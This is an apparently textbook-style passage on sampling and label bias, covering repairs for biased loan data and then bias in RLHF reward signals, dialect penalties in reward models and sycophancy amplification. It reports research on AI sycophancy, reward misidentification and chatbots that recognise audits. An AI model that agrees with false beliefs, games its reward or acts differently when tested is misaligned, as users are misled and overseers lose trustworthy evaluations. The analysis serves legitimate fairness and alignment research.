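To compare the repairs, suppose that half of the borrowers in each language group have a steady job. In both groups, 80% of people with a steady job repay and 20% of people without one do, so half of each group repays. The majority's files show this correctly. The minority's files show 300 repayers, either because clerks recorded 40% of repayers as defaulters or because the files of four in seven repayers never arrived.

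| Minority speakers | Steady job, repaid | Steady job, defaulted | No steady job, repaid | No steady job, defaulted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong labels: the truth | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Wrong labels: the files | 240 | 260 | 60 | 440 |
| Missing files: the truth | 560 | 140 | 140 | 560 |
| Missing files: the files | 240 | 140 | 60 | 560 |

### Reweighting

Reweighting gives some training examples more influence than others, so a file with a weight of 2 counts as two files. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) weight the disadvantaged group's positives so that both groups have the same recorded odds. For the bank, that weight is 7/3, which makes the minority's 300 positives count as 700, equal to the number of minority defaulters.

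The weight multiplies the odds of repayment that the model learns by 7/3. The missing files had multiplied them by 3/7, so the two cancel and every probability comes back exactly. Wrong labels had instead turned a true probability p into 0.6p, and reweighting turns that into

1.4p / (1 + 0.8p).

The last column of the table shows a different repair, which divides each learned probability by 0.6.

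| Why the files show 300 repayers | True probability | Learned | After reweighting | After dividing by 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing files | 0.3 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.26 |
| Missing files | 0.9 | 0.79 | 0.90 | 1.32 |
| Wrong labels | 0.3 | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Wrong labels | 0.9 | 0.54 | 0.73 | 0.90 |
| A real difference | 0.3 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| A real difference | 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.95 | 1.50 |

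When the labels are wrong, the reweighted files show the correct repayment rate of 50%, and the gap between the groups disappears. A bank that approves anyone whose predicted probability of repayment is above 0.5 also makes the right decisions. But if it requires 0.7, it still rejects minority speakers whose true probability is between 0.7 and 0.83. If it sets interest rates by risk, it charges a borrower with a 10% risk of default as though the risk were 27%. Comparing the groups' repayment rates, or their approval rates at a cut-off of 0.5, would not reveal either mistake.

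The best-known version of this repair, which Kamiran and Calders published in 2012 as "reweighing", adjusts the weights in both groups until group and label are unrelated. In the bank's files, it would bring the share of repayers in each group to the overall share, 40%. Favier and colleagues show that reweighing exactly reverses selection on the outcome only if the selection left the overall share of positives unchanged. Here the missing files lowered that share from 50% to 40%, so everyone's odds of repayment end up at two thirds of their true value. This treats the groups alike but makes all borrowers look riskier than they are.

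### Correcting, changing or replacing labels

If clerks flip a share f of positives and a share g of negatives at random, the bank can recover the true probability by solving the earlier formula:

true probability = (learned probability − g) / (1 − f − g).

With f = 0.4 and g = 0, the correction divides the learned probability by 0.6. But f is hard to estimate. The recheck of 100 recorded defaulters could easily find 20 repayers or 37 instead of the expected 29. Those counts give flip rates of 32% and 46%, which would correct a learned probability of 0.54 to 0.79 and 1.0. The bank would need a larger recheck before relying on the corrected figures for individual decisions.

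*Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) builds label flip rates into training methods that also enforce a fairness constraint. It shows, in theory and in experiments with artificially corrupted labels, that enforcing equality between groups while ignoring flipped labels can do harm.

Massaging, another method from Kamiran and Calders, changes labels without checking which ones are wrong. A model ranks everyone, and the developer changes the labels closest to the decision boundary. Negative labels become positive in the disadvantaged group, and positive labels become negative in the other, until the recorded rates match. If the bank changes the same number of labels in each group, it has to change 100 per group.

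Massaging can improve decisions while making the data less accurate. Suppose the bank's labels are wrong. The 100 highest-ranked minority defaulters, whom massaging relabels as repayers, all have steady jobs, and about 62 of them really repaid. The 100 lowest-ranked majority repayers, whom it relabels as defaulters, all really repaid, so every one of those changes is a mistake. The number of wrong labels rises from 200 to about 276. But the share of minority speakers with steady jobs who are recorded as having repaid also rises, from 48% to 68%, so a model with a cut-off of 0.5 will approve them, as it should.

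When the label measures the wrong thing, as when medical cost was used to measure illness, the developer should replace it. Favier and colleagues point out that balancing the cost labels between Black and White patients would not be enough, because a repair has to change the labels of the right patients. Changing the wrong ones could make the data even less accurate.

### Collecting more data

Collecting more records helps if the sample is too small or unrepresentative, but not if the new records contain the same labelling errors. *More Data Can Lead Us Astray* (2022) shows that such errors can also mislead a developer about how to collect data. It compares five algorithms that choose which examples to label next. One of them, uncertainty sampling, picks the cases where the model's predictions are least certain. It produced the smallest accuracy gap between men and women when measured against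 the recorded labels, but the largest when measured against the outcome those labels stood for. The same pattern appeared in data on offensive language.

Selective labels require data on people the usual decision would exclude. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (2022) studies models that predict the results of laboratory tests so that doctors can skip unnecessary ones. Once doctors act on the predictions, nobody learns the results of the skipped tests. The paper proposes randomising some of the alerts to doctors and giving more weight to results from people who were unlikely to be tested. In simulations, this recovered the models' true performance even when unrecorded information had influenced who was tested.

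A bank could do the same by lending to a random one in 20 of the applicants it would normally reject and giving each of them a weight of 20. Some of these borrowers would default, but the bank would learn outcomes that reweighting past loans can't provide.

### Withholding the group or moving the cut-off

A developer can remove group membership from the inputs, which researchers call "fairness through unawareness". In the wrongly labelled files, 640 of the 1,000 people with steady jobs are labelled as repayers, so the bank's model would give them all 0.64 instead of 0.8, which is still enough for approval at a cut-off of 0.5. The repair works here because people with the same features repay equally often, and because the majority's correct labels dilute the errors. It would do much less if a proxy such as postcode revealed a person's language, and it would discard useful information if the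 groups really differed.

The bank could also keep the model unchanged and use a different cut-off for minority speakers. Lost files and random flips both preserve the order of people within a group, so some cut-off always reproduces the right decisions. For example, to lend to everyone with a true probability above 0.7, the bank should set the cut-off for minority speakers at 0.50 if files are missing, 0.42 if labels are wrong, and 0.70 if the difference is real. Favier and colleagues likewise conclude that the biased data alone cannot show which cut-off is right.

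### When closing a gap makes the model less fair

Favier and colleagues start from a hypothetical fair world and assume that bias distorts it into the data a developer sees. They describe this world in two ways. In one, both groups have the same base rate. In the other, which they call "we're all equal", people with the same features have the same chance of a positive outcome whatever their group, although the groups may differ in their features. They combine each description with label bias and selection bias.

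| | Does the fair model meet the fairness criterion on the biased data? | Can the data rule this combination out? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal base rates, label bias | Yes | Yes |
| Equal base rates, selection bias | No | No |
| Equal chances given features, label bias | Yes | Yes |
| Equal chances given features, selection bias | Yes | Yes |

When base rates are equal, the table's entries for the two biases differ because wrong labels don't change which people are in the files. A model that approves everyone with a steady job approves half of each group in the wrongly labelled files. Closing the demographic parity gap is then a reasonable aim, though it doesn't guarantee that the model will approve the right people.

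Missing files do change which borrowers are in the data. Only 380 of the 1,000 minority speakers on file have steady jobs, so the same model approves 38% of them, compared with 50% of majority speakers. To close this 12-point gap, the bank could approve another 120 minority speakers, about a fifth of those without steady jobs. Applying the same rule to all 1,400 minority borrowers would approve about 60% of them, including about 135 people who have only a 20% chance of repaying. The approval gap would be zero in the files, but the model would favour minority speakers and make worse decisions about them.

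Data can sometimes contradict a proposed explanation, as the second column of the table implies. In one of Favier and colleagues' toy data sets, 45 of 63 men and 10 of 37 women have a positive label. Every man with a doctorate has a positive label and no man with only a bachelor's degree does, so random flips cannot have affected the men, and their true rate is 71%. Among women with doctorates, two thirds have a positive label, so flips can have removed at most a third of the women's positives. The women's true rate is therefore at most 41%, which means label bias alone cannot have produced these data from equal base rates.

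However, the data do fit label bias if we assume that people with equal degrees have equal chances, because the women's rate is two thirds of the men's at every level of education. A constant ratio of odds, rather than of probabilities, would have suggested selection bias. In either case, withholding sex from the model would be a sensible repair.

These checks need accurate probabilities for every kind of person, and they fail if bias within a group depends on people's features. Favier and colleagues assumed that it doesn't, but later called that assumption "unrealistic". For example, an employer may reject people with foreign-sounding names more often than other people from the same minority. The proofs are more useful for showing that a repair can fail than for certifying that one will work.

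### The supposed trade-off between fairness and accuracy

Wrong labels can make it seem that a fairer model must be less accurate, as researchers often assume. In the bank's wrongly labelled files, only 48% of minority speakers with steady jobs appear to repay, so the most accurate model on them approves majority speakers with steady jobs and rejects every minority speaker.

| Model | Errors according to the files | True errors |
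|---|---|---|
| Rejects all minority speakers | 500 | 700 |
| Approves everyone with a steady job | 520 | 400 |

According to the files, treating the groups alike costs 20 extra errors among 2,000 people. In reality it prevents 300.

In *Unlocking Fairness* (2019), Wick, Tristan and colleagues tested this idea on simulated data. They generated data that were fair by both descriptions, added increasing amounts of label or selection bias, and trained models with and without repairs. When they tested the models on fair data, fairness and accuracy rose together. Favier and colleagues analyse these results.

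The results also depended on the type of bias. One repair penalised the model for any demographic parity gap in its training data. It worked under label bias but overcorrected under selection bias, which is consistent with the proofs. Another version computed the same penalty on a separate representative, unlabelled sample and performed well under both. This suggests that a bank with missing files could use a list of all its borrowers to compute the right demographic parity gap, even if it didn't know who had repaid.

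The evidence on reweighing is less clear. Favier and colleagues say that it overshot under selection bias in this experiment, but they also say the results show that it addresses selection bias specifically. In their own simulations, it did worse than expected against selection bias. They suggest this may be because they combined it with a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees.

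### Eight repairs tested on clean data

Legast and colleagues tested eight repairs on the student data into which they had planted known biases. They also used random forests, and reweighing worked well against selection bias, so the choice of model probably does not explain the earlier failure. Three of the repairs were reweighing, massaging and withholding the student's sex. The other five changed predictions after training:

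- **Equalized odds adjustment** changes some predictions at random to bring the groups' error rates together.
- **Calibrated equalized odds** gives some randomly chosen people their group's average score, which narrows differences in error rates while preserving calibration.
- **Reject option classification** changes the predictions the model was least sure about, always in favour of the disadvantaged group and against the other. Legast and colleagues tried it with three targets: demographic parity, equal opportunity, and average odds, which averages the gaps in true and false positive rates.

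The table shows how the repaired models performed on clean test data. Malicious selection removes men who passed and women who failed. Self-selection removes mostly men with low marks.

| Repair | Label bias | Malicious selection | Self-selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reweighing | Mostly helped | Helped | Helped |
| Massaging | Mostly helped | Harmed | Harmed |
| Withholding sex | Mostly helped | Helped | Helped |
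| Equalized odds adjustment | Mixed | Mixed | Mixed |
| Calibrated equalized odds | Harmed or had no effect | Harmed | Never helped |
| Reject option, demographic parity | Helped most at moderate and high levels | Harmed | Harmed |
| Reject option, equal opportunity or average odds | Mixed, though often fairer between groups | Mixed | Harmed |

Massaging and reject option classification both assume that the data make the disadvantaged group look worse than it is. Self-selection has the opposite effect, because it makes the remaining men look better than men in general. Both repairs can only change results in men's favour, so they increased the error. A developer who knew that a gap existed, but not which way the data were wrong, could easily have chosen either one.

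Testing on biased data would often have led to the wrong choice. In the science course, where men made up 82% of students, the two best repairs for label bias were versions of reject option classification, one aimed at demographic parity and the other at equal opportunity. On the biased test data, both appeared to reduce accuracy and do little for fairness. Massaging, withholding sex and the equalized odds adjustment looked good on the biased data, but all three greatly reduced accuracy on the clean data.

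Withholding sex worked well largely because of the data chosen, in which men and women had similar pass rates. The researchers expect this repair to work less well when other features reveal the group. They also note that their few data sets differ in several ways at once, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of group size, base rate and strength of bias on a repair.

### One constraint for two kinds of bias

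Blum and Stangl provide the best argument for relying on a metric. They prove that training a model to make as few errors as possible while equalising true positive rates across groups can recover the best classifier even when the training data has missing files, wrong labels or both. The developer doesn't need to know which bias is present or how large it is.

In the bank's wrongly labelled files, approving everyone with a steady job gives a true positive rate of 80% in both groups, 400 of 500 recorded repayers among majority speakers and 240 of 300 among minority speakers. The random label flips removed the same share of repayers from minority speakers with and without steady jobs, so they left that group's rate unchanged. The model that rejects every minority speaker has true positive rates of 80% and zero, so the constraint that the rates be equal rules it out, even though it makes fewer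 recorded errors. Under that constraint, the bank could reject all minority speakers only if it rejected all majority speakers too, which would produce 800 recorded errors. Because the majority's labels are correct, rejecting that whole group adds too many errors for this model to be chosen.

The theorem assumes that the best classifier approves the same share of each group and has the same error rate η in each, with errors spread evenly over everyone. Write r for the disadvantaged group's share of the population, β₊ and β₋ for the shares of its positives and negatives that stay in the data, and ν for the share of its remaining positives that get a negative label. The constraint recovers the best classifier if

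(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₊(1 − 2ν) − ηβ₋] > 0, and

(1 − r)(1 − 2η) + r[(1 − η)β₋ − ηβ₊(1 − 2ν)] > 0.

For the bank, r is 0.5, η is 0.2, ν is 0.4 and no files are missing, so the two expressions equal 0.28 and 0.68. If the disadvantaged group made up 95% of borrowers, the first would be negative, and rejecting everyone would produce the fewest recorded errors. The conditions hold for any strength of bias if the group is at most a third of the population and η is below 0.25.

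Other metrics do less well. Equalized odds, for example, also recovers the best classifier when only positives are missing, but not when labels are wrong. In the wrongly labelled files, the best classifier appears to approve 260 of 700 minority defaulters (37%) but 100 of 500 majority defaulters (20%), so it violates equalized odds. Choosing the right constraint therefore requires some thought about what caused the bias.

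In *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?*, Sharma and Deshpande (2023) show that Blum and Stangl's conditions are necessary as well as sufficient. They extend the result to error rates that vary from person to person, up to a limit. They also prove versions for any distribution of data under further assumptions, for example that the classifier may leave some cases undecided.

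The assumption of equal base rates is the hardest to justify. If minority speakers did repay less often, the files would be correct and the constraint would make the model slightly worse, with 520 true errors instead of 500. In this example, a mistaken repair adds 20 errors, while failing to repair wrong labels adds 300. But the comparison would change with other numbers, and a bank may lose far more from a default than from turning away a good borrower.

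Practical tests have been less encouraging than the theorem. *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms* (2022) simulates missing positives under the theorem's assumptions, using three features and an equalized odds constraint. Getting close to the theoretical result often took a prohibitive amount of data, and the result failed completely when the researchers relaxed some of the assumptions. The paper also points out that the theorem concerns yes-or-no decisions. A bank that uses the model's probabilities to set interest rates would still have the wrong probabilities.

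*On Comparing Fair Classifiers under Data Bias* (2023) introduces the same kinds of bias into training data but leaves the test data unchanged. Many methods from standard software packages were highly vulnerable to this bias, but reweighing and exponentiated gradient, which enforces a fairness constraint during training, remained stable.

Legast and colleagues left out methods of that kind, arguing that a constraint during training can lead a model to select the worst-qualified members of a minority over better-qualified members of the same minority. They did test equal opportunity as a correction after training, but the repaired models kept some of the label bias. This does not contradict the theorem, because their wrong labels clustered near the pass mark rather than occurring at random.

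### Removing group information from a model's representation

Fair representation learning is meant to remove information about group membership from a neural network's internal representation of each example, not just from the input features. In a common version, a second network learns to predict the group from the representation, while the main network learns to produce representations that make this prediction fail.

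Jones, De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Fair Representation Learning for Performance-Sensitive Tasks*, prove that removing group information from a model's representations cannot improve predictions when the test data come from the same distribution as the training data. An ordinary model learns group information only if that information helps predict the label in training. If the test data follow the same pattern, the information helps there too, and removing it makes predictions worse. The method can help only if the pattern disappears when the model is in use.

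The researchers tested this in 660 training runs on medical images. When training and test data matched, the method never clearly beat ordinary training. They then added three kinds of bias to the training data and tested on the original images. The method helped the disadvantaged group mainly when the bias had changed how that group's images looked and the group was easy to identify from the images. It helped little when the bias had changed disease rates or labels. When the group was hard to identify from the images, the method reduced accuracy for both groups, probably because the network could not remove the group information without also losing signs of disease.

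### Repairing several biases at once

Sampling bias and label bias can offset each other so that a metric detects neither. Blum and Stangl give an example in which a quarter of each group is positive and the features predict the outcome perfectly. Suppose 300 of 1,200 minority borrowers repay. Two thirds of the 900 defaulters' files go missing, leaving 300, and clerks record half of the repayers as defaulters. The files then show 150 repayers out of 600 borrowers, which is a quarter, the same share as in the majority.

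The groups' recorded rates are equal, so reweighting would use a weight of 1 and change nothing. Yet only half of the people who are certain to repay have the right label, so training on these files favors neither approving nor rejecting them. Equal opportunity can still recover the right decisions if the theorem's conditions hold, because it does not depend on the overall rate.

A developer who has measured both biases can correct them one at a time, starting with the one that occurred last. Suppose a recheck of the 300 recorded repayers and 700 recorded defaulters finds that 100 of the defaulters actually repaid, and the bank finds in its branch ledgers another 200 repayers whose files never arrived. The clerks worked only on the files that reached them, so their errors came after the files went missing, and the developer corrects those errors first. A borrower whose true probability of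 repaying is 0.9 has odds of 9. The missing files reduce these odds to 6, a probability of 0.86, and the clerks' errors then reduce the probability to 0.64.

To repair this, the bank should first divide by 0.75, the share of repayers the clerks recorded correctly, which gives 0.86 again. It should then multiply the odds by 1.5 to allow for the missing files, which gives 0.9. Doing these steps in the wrong order would give 0.97.

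## Sampling and label bias in reward signals

Much of the data that shapes a chatbot records only which of two answers someone preferred, whereas a loan file records an event. This preference data can suffer from sampling bias, label bias and confounding, as loan files can. It also goes through two more stages of training before it affects anyone, and those stages can make a small bias much larger.

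### How choices become behaviour

The usual method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A rater sees a prompt x and two answers, y and y′, and picks one. From many such choices the developer trains a reward model, which gives every answer a score r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry formula connects the scores to the choices:

P(y preferred to y′) = 1 / (1 + exp(−[r(x, y) − r(x, y′)])).

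If two answers have equal scores, the chance that a rater prefers y is 50%. If y scores one point higher, the chance is 73%. Training adjusts the scores until these probabilities match the raters' choices as closely as possible. Adding the same number to every score for one prompt doesn't change the probabilities, so the reward model learns only how answers to the same prompt compare.

The developer then trains the language model to produce high-scoring answers, with a penalty for moving too far from its original behaviour. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, start from the ideal result of this training, in which each answer's new probability is proportional to its original probability times exp(βr). The number β measures how hard the training pushes towards high scores. If the reward model fits the raters' choices exactly, it follows that for any two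 answers

new odds = original odds × (preference odds)^β.

Suppose the original model gives two answers equally often and 55% of raters prefer the first, for odds of 1.22. With β at 10, the new odds are 7.4, so the trained model gives the first answer 88% of the time. Real training only approximates this result, but a slight majority among raters can still become a large majority in the model's answers.

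Bias can enter the preference data at four points.

| Point of entry | Kind of bias | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Which prompts and answers the developer collects | Sampling bias | Hardly any of the texts are in a minority dialect |
| Which people rate them | Sampling bias | Most raters come from one country |
| How a rater judges | Label bias | A rater marks an answer down for its dialect |
| What links raters to prompts | Confounding | Doctors ask the medical questions and also rate the answers |

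### Gaps in the sampled answers

A reward model can score well on held-out comparisons and still be badly wrong about behavior missing from its data. Tien, He and colleagues showed this with simulated robots in *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022). In one task, an arm had to reach a target. The learned reward picked the better of two movements in 96.6% of test comparisons, but an arm trained on it reached the target only 10% of the time, compared with 83% for an arm trained on the true reward. The arm trained on the learned reward had learned to fold up and spin. In another task, a robot had to feed a patient. Nearly all the example movements approached the mouth from the front, so the learned reward kept rising as the spoon went past the mouth and behind the patient's head.

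The same problem arises with text when two qualities usually occur together. In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) used answers already scored for truthfulness and instruction-following. They defined the true reward as one quarter truthfulness and three quarters instruction-following, then trained reward models on data with different correlations between the two scores. On pairs where one answer was more truthful and the other followed instructions better, accuracy was 64.5% after training on uncorrelated scores and 57.8% when the correlation was 0.9. On new pairs similar to the training data, accuracy fell only from 69.3% to 67.6%. The correlation in the full data set is 0.63, so ordinary preference data contain fairly few of the pairs that would separate the two qualities.

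### People who rate answers to their own prompts

Kobalczyk and van der Schaar treat preference data as if it came from a medical study. Each rater has a hypothetical choice for every possible prompt and pair of answers, just as each patient has one outcome with a drug and another without it. The data reveal only the choices for the texts that the rater actually saw. Three assumptions together allow a developer to work out the average of the other choices:

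- **Consistency:** the recorded choice is the one this person would make on seeing these texts.
- **Unconfoundedness:** which texts people see is unrelated to the choices they would make.
- **Positivity:** every combination of prompt and answers has some chance of appearing.

No data set could include every possible text, so Kobalczyk and van der Schaar require positivity only for features such as topic, tone and accuracy. To do this, they also assume that these features capture everything that influences raters.

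Unconfoundedness fails when people type their own questions and then choose between two answers, because their interests affect both what they ask and which answer they choose. Suppose 80% of medical experts and 30% of other people prefer answers full of technical terms. Suppose also that experts write 90% of the prompts about rare diseases and 10% of the prompts about common ones. Technical answers will then win 75% of the comparisons about rare diseases and 35% of those about common ones. If the developer instead assigned prompts at random to a pool that was half experts, technical answers would win 55% of the time on both topics.

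The 75% figure correctly predicts what people who now ask about rare diseases want. As with the bank's regions, the problem arises when the population changes. If a newly diagnosed patient asks the question, the reward model attributes the experts' preference to the topic.

To measure the damage, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar used a public data set in which raters had judged some pairs of answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The prompts in the helpfulness part were mostly requests for assistance, while those in the harmlessness part were meant to provoke harmful replies. Other researchers had already added synthetic labels showing which answer would win by the other standard. These labels made it possible to vary how often the rater's objective matched the type of prompt, from half of the 30,000 training examples to all of them.

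They trained three reward models that each took the rater's objective as an input. The basic model added it to the other inputs. The second used one shared representation of the text and a separate output for each objective. The third also used adversarial training to remove information about the objective from the shared representation. The table shows accuracy on test pairs where objective and prompt type did not match.

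| Training examples that matched | Basic | Separate outputs | Separate outputs, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60.0% | 62.9% | 63.7% |
| 80% | 56.7% | 58.6% | 61.3% |
| 90% | 55.9% | 56.3% | 58.9% |
| 100% | 54.9% | 53.8% | 53.5% |

Once every training example matched, all three models did little better than chance on mismatched pairs. Accuracy on matched pairs rose slightly over the same range, from 61% to 64% for the basic model and from 66% to 68% for the other two. A developer with only matched test data would therefore have missed the decline on mismatched pairs.

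The researchers gave the models each rater's objective, which in effect adjusted for the confounder. Accuracy fell because some combinations of objective and prompt were rare or missing, which is a failure of positivity. Real preference data seldom record what a rater was trying to achieve, so developers usually face both confounding and positivity failures. The experiment also concerned objectives rather than groups of people, and half of its test relied on synthetic labels.

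### Reward models and African American Language

Mire, Aysola and colleagues (*Rejected Dialects*, 2025) tested 17 reward models on African American Language, which Sap and colleagues called African American English. They took 1,843 prompts from a standard test of reward models, each with a better and a worse answer, and translated the prompts and answers into the dialect using rules of grammar and pronunciation. A model is accurate if it scores the better answer higher.

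All 17 models were less accurate on the translated texts. The average drop was 4 percentage points, the largest was 7, and 12 of the drops were statistically significant. In one case, the prompt asked for a partner's iPhone PIN. The model scored a refusal higher in mainstream English, but scored the answer "1234" higher after translation.

Mire and colleagues also compared the scores of the same answer in each dialect. Every model scored the mainstream version higher, by 0.44 to 1.03 standard deviations. This fault is separate from the loss of accuracy, because a fixed penalty for dialect cancels out when both answers being compared are in the dialect. The penalty matters when a language model could answer in either dialect. All 17 models gave higher scores to mainstream answers even when the prompt was in African American Language, so training on these scores would push a chatbot away from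 the user's dialect.

The results differed for 2,365 pairs of texts with both versions written by people. Six models scored the mainstream version significantly higher, nine scored the African American Language version significantly higher, and two showed no significant difference. These texts were mostly social media posts with no prompt, unlike the texts reward models normally score, so the disagreement does not show that the first result was wrong.

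The translations themselves are one possible cause of the difference, since the models may have reacted partly to odd spellings such as "abat" for "about" and "deh" for "the". Speakers of the dialect had rated the naturalness of one set of translation rules at 3 out of 5. A classifier that estimates how closely a text resembles African American Language gave the original answers an average of 0.06, the translated answers 0.10 and the human-written texts 0.39.

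The training data may also have contained too little of the dialect. Where those data were public, the same classifier gave them an average score of only 0.05 to 0.08. Too few of the raters may have spoken the dialect, or raters may have marked answers down for using it. Mire and colleagues' data cannot separate these explanations, but a new experiment could, because each explanation implies a different result.

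| Explanation | Experiment | Result that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Translation errors | Have speakers of the dialect write the prompts and answers, and separately add meaningless misspellings to mainstream texts | Accuracy falls with the misspellings but not with the natural dialect |
| Too few texts | Train reward models that differ only in how many dialect texts they see, with the same raters throughout | The gap closes as the number of texts grows |
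| Unrepresentative raters | Have the current raters and a random sample of the dialect's speakers judge the same pairs | The two groups choose differently |
| Biased judgements | Randomly show each rater an answer in one dialect or the other, against the same rival answer | The same content wins less often in the dialect |

The last experiment should include speakers of the dialect as raters. If they mark the dialect down too, recruiting more of them will not remove the penalty. Biased judgement is plausible, since Sap and colleagues found that telling workers about a tweet's dialect changed how they rated it. However, those workers were rating offensiveness, not the quality of a chatbot's answers.

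*LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) offers a template for the first experiment. The study gave six language models real texts in the dialect and compared the probabilities they assigned to possible continuations. All six assigned higher probability to continuations in standard English. Translation errors cannot explain this result, but it concerns language models' predictions, not reward models' scores.

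### Scores that depend on who is asking

A biased reward model matters only if it changes what the language model does. In *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance*, Demir, Shen and colleagues (2026) traced one bias from the reward model to the language model. They wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they mentioned a man or a woman, or a Black or a white person, and kept the pairs where this should not affect the answer. The reward model gave identical answers higher scores when the prompt mentioned a man or a white person.

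Such a constant bonus would have no effect, because training compares answers to the same prompt. But the reward model also ranked answers differently depending on the group. If it scores a warm tone higher when the prompt mentions a woman and a direct list higher when it mentions a man, the language model learns to answer the two prompts differently.

The researchers first trained a small language model on 10,000 conversations with no mention of people. The model treated the groups alike but was not very helpful. A thousand steps of ordinary reinforcement learning made it more helpful but also widened the differences between groups, both in yes-or-no decisions and in written answers. The written answers differed by group in their advice, their tone and the ability the model assumed the person had. This is direct evidence that reward training can create a gap, but it comes from one small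 language model and one reward model, and other AI models graded the written answers.

Similarly, *Bias at the End of the Score* (2026) reports that race and gender predict the scores reward models give to images, and that training an image generator on those scores changes who appears in its pictures.

Finished chatbots do not always show such gaps. In *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, Vohra and Ravikiran (2026) sent five models 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and medical triage, using applications that differed only in the applicant's name. None of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. Their method did detect disparities of known size that they had planted, so the null result was not simply due to an insensitive test. However, the models nearly always identified an obvious audit as one, and candidate order mattered as much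 as any demographic difference. Demir and colleagues argue that tests with fixed answers miss differences in advice and tone, which these audits did not measure.

### How training amplifies agreement with the user

Sycophancy is the tendency of a chatbot to agree with a user's stated belief even when the belief is false. Shapira and colleagues explain how a preference for agreement among raters becomes stronger in training. Take a prompt that expresses a false belief, and divide the possible answers into those that agree and those that correct the user. Let m₁ be the average of exp(βr) among the agreeing answers and m₀ the average among the corrections, both weighted by how often the original model gives each answer. Then

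new odds of agreeing = original odds × m₁ / m₀.

Training increases agreement exactly when m₁ is greater than m₀. The agreement rate after training also depends on how often the original model agreed. If m₁/m₀ is 7.4, a model that agreed 50% of the time will agree 88% of the time after training, while one that agreed 1% of the time will agree 7% of the time. When β is large, a few agreeing answers with very high scores can dominate the average.

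When β is small, only the average scores matter. These depend on the log odds with which raters prefer agreeing answers to corrections, so training may not increase agreement even if raters favour it in most comparisons. Suppose raters prefer an agreeing answer to each of nine corrections 60% of the time, but prefer it to a tenth, unusually clear correction only 1% of the time. The agreeing answer wins 54% of all comparisons, but its average log odds are slightly negative because the strong preference for the tenth correction outweighs the nine weak preferences for agreement. Training with a small β would therefore make the model correct the user more often.

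To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues added a mistaken belief to each of a set of factual questions. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the belief and 64 that corrected it. Public reward models gave the agreeing answers a higher average score on roughly 30–40% of the questions. The researchers then had a language model write several answers to each question and kept the one with the highest score. As the number of answers grew, agreement became more common on the questions where agreeing answers had scored higher and less common on the others, as the theory predicts.

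The source of the raters' preference is less certain. Raters may like supportive answers, or they may share the user's mistake. If they share it, the bias should be worst when people rate answers to their own prompts, since the same belief then affects both the prompt and the choice. Shapira and colleagues conjecture this but have not tested it. Sycophancy can also lead a model to treat groups differently, because a group that more often mentions false beliefs in its questions gets worse answers.

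### Raters under strain

A rater's judgement may also change with working conditions. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that people who spend long periods rating distressing material come to prefer answers that offer immediate, unconditional emotional support. They have a plan for testing this hypothesis but no data from raters.

They calculate how a small effect on ratings could become a larger one in the trained model. Suppose a fifth of ratings come from people under strain, and strain makes them 15 percentage points more likely to pick the more validating answer. Across all ratings, the chance of picking that answer rises by 3 points, say from 50% to 53%, and the difference in reward between the two answers rises by 0.12. With β at 10, the trained model would give the validating answer 77% of the time instead of 50%.

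As with the clerks' errors, more data of the same kind would not cancel the shift. Shared conditions also make the data less informative than they look. If 1,000 raters work in groups of 200 and the correlation between members of a group is 0.1, their ratings carry as much information as those of about 48 independent people. The usual test on held-out comparisons would not reveal the bias either, because those comparisons come from the same strained raters.

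Two of Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk's five predictions are that a rater's preference for unconditional validation grows with exposure to distressing content, and that the effect on chatbots is strongest for prompts about trauma or loneliness and weakest for neutral questions. Outsiders can look for the second pattern in a chatbot's answers, but finding it wouldn't establish the cause, because a company might have designed its chatbot to be warm in those conversations. Testing the cause requires either the companies' own records or an experiment that varies raters' working conditions, and the experiment would need ethical review.

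### When AI models do the rating

Developers increasingly replace human raters with language models, which are cheaper and do not get tired, but the models' errors can still differ between groups. *Fairness or Fluency?* (2026) found that AI judges were consistently better at comparing answers in European languages than in African ones. When the two answers were in different languages, most judges favoured the one in English. This may be partly because English text is more predictable to these models, but predictability did not fully explain the preference.

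The evidence is weaker on whether AI raters reproduce some people's judgements better than others'. In *Multi-Perspective LLM Annotations for Valid Analyses in Subjective Tasks*, Mehrotra, Visokay and Gligorić (2026) compared eight language models with human raters of known age, gender and education. When GPT-5.2 estimated how offensive people aged 50 or over would find a set of comments, it missed their average rating by more than 24 percentage points with each of three prompts. Its average error across age groups was 14 points with the best prompt. Its politeness estimates were also least accurate for people aged 50 or over.

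But on three other data sets, about irony, sarcasm and hate speech, the researchers ran 21 tests for differences in another model's error rate between groups of raters, and none was significant after correction. The largest gap was on sarcasm, where the model disagreed with 38% of Black raters' labels and with 23–30% of those from other ethnic groups. That gap could be due to chance, because only 117 labels came from Black raters.

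Combining several AI judges helps less than one might expect because they tend to make the same mistakes. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) tested juries made up of similar judges. Predictions of jury accuracy that assumed independent errors were typically off by 8 to 9 percentage points, while those that allowed for shared errors were off by less than one point.

Developers usually check an AI judge against human labels, but *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) points out that this measures agreement with those humans rather than correctness. If the judge and the humans both mark down a dialect, the judge will score very well. Developers can correct for the humans' error rates if they know them, much as the bank could correct for its clerks' flip rates. The correction assumes that, given the right answer, the judge's errors are unrelated to the humans'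 errors. This assumption is doubtful for a model that learned from similar human judgements.

### Disagreement that is not error

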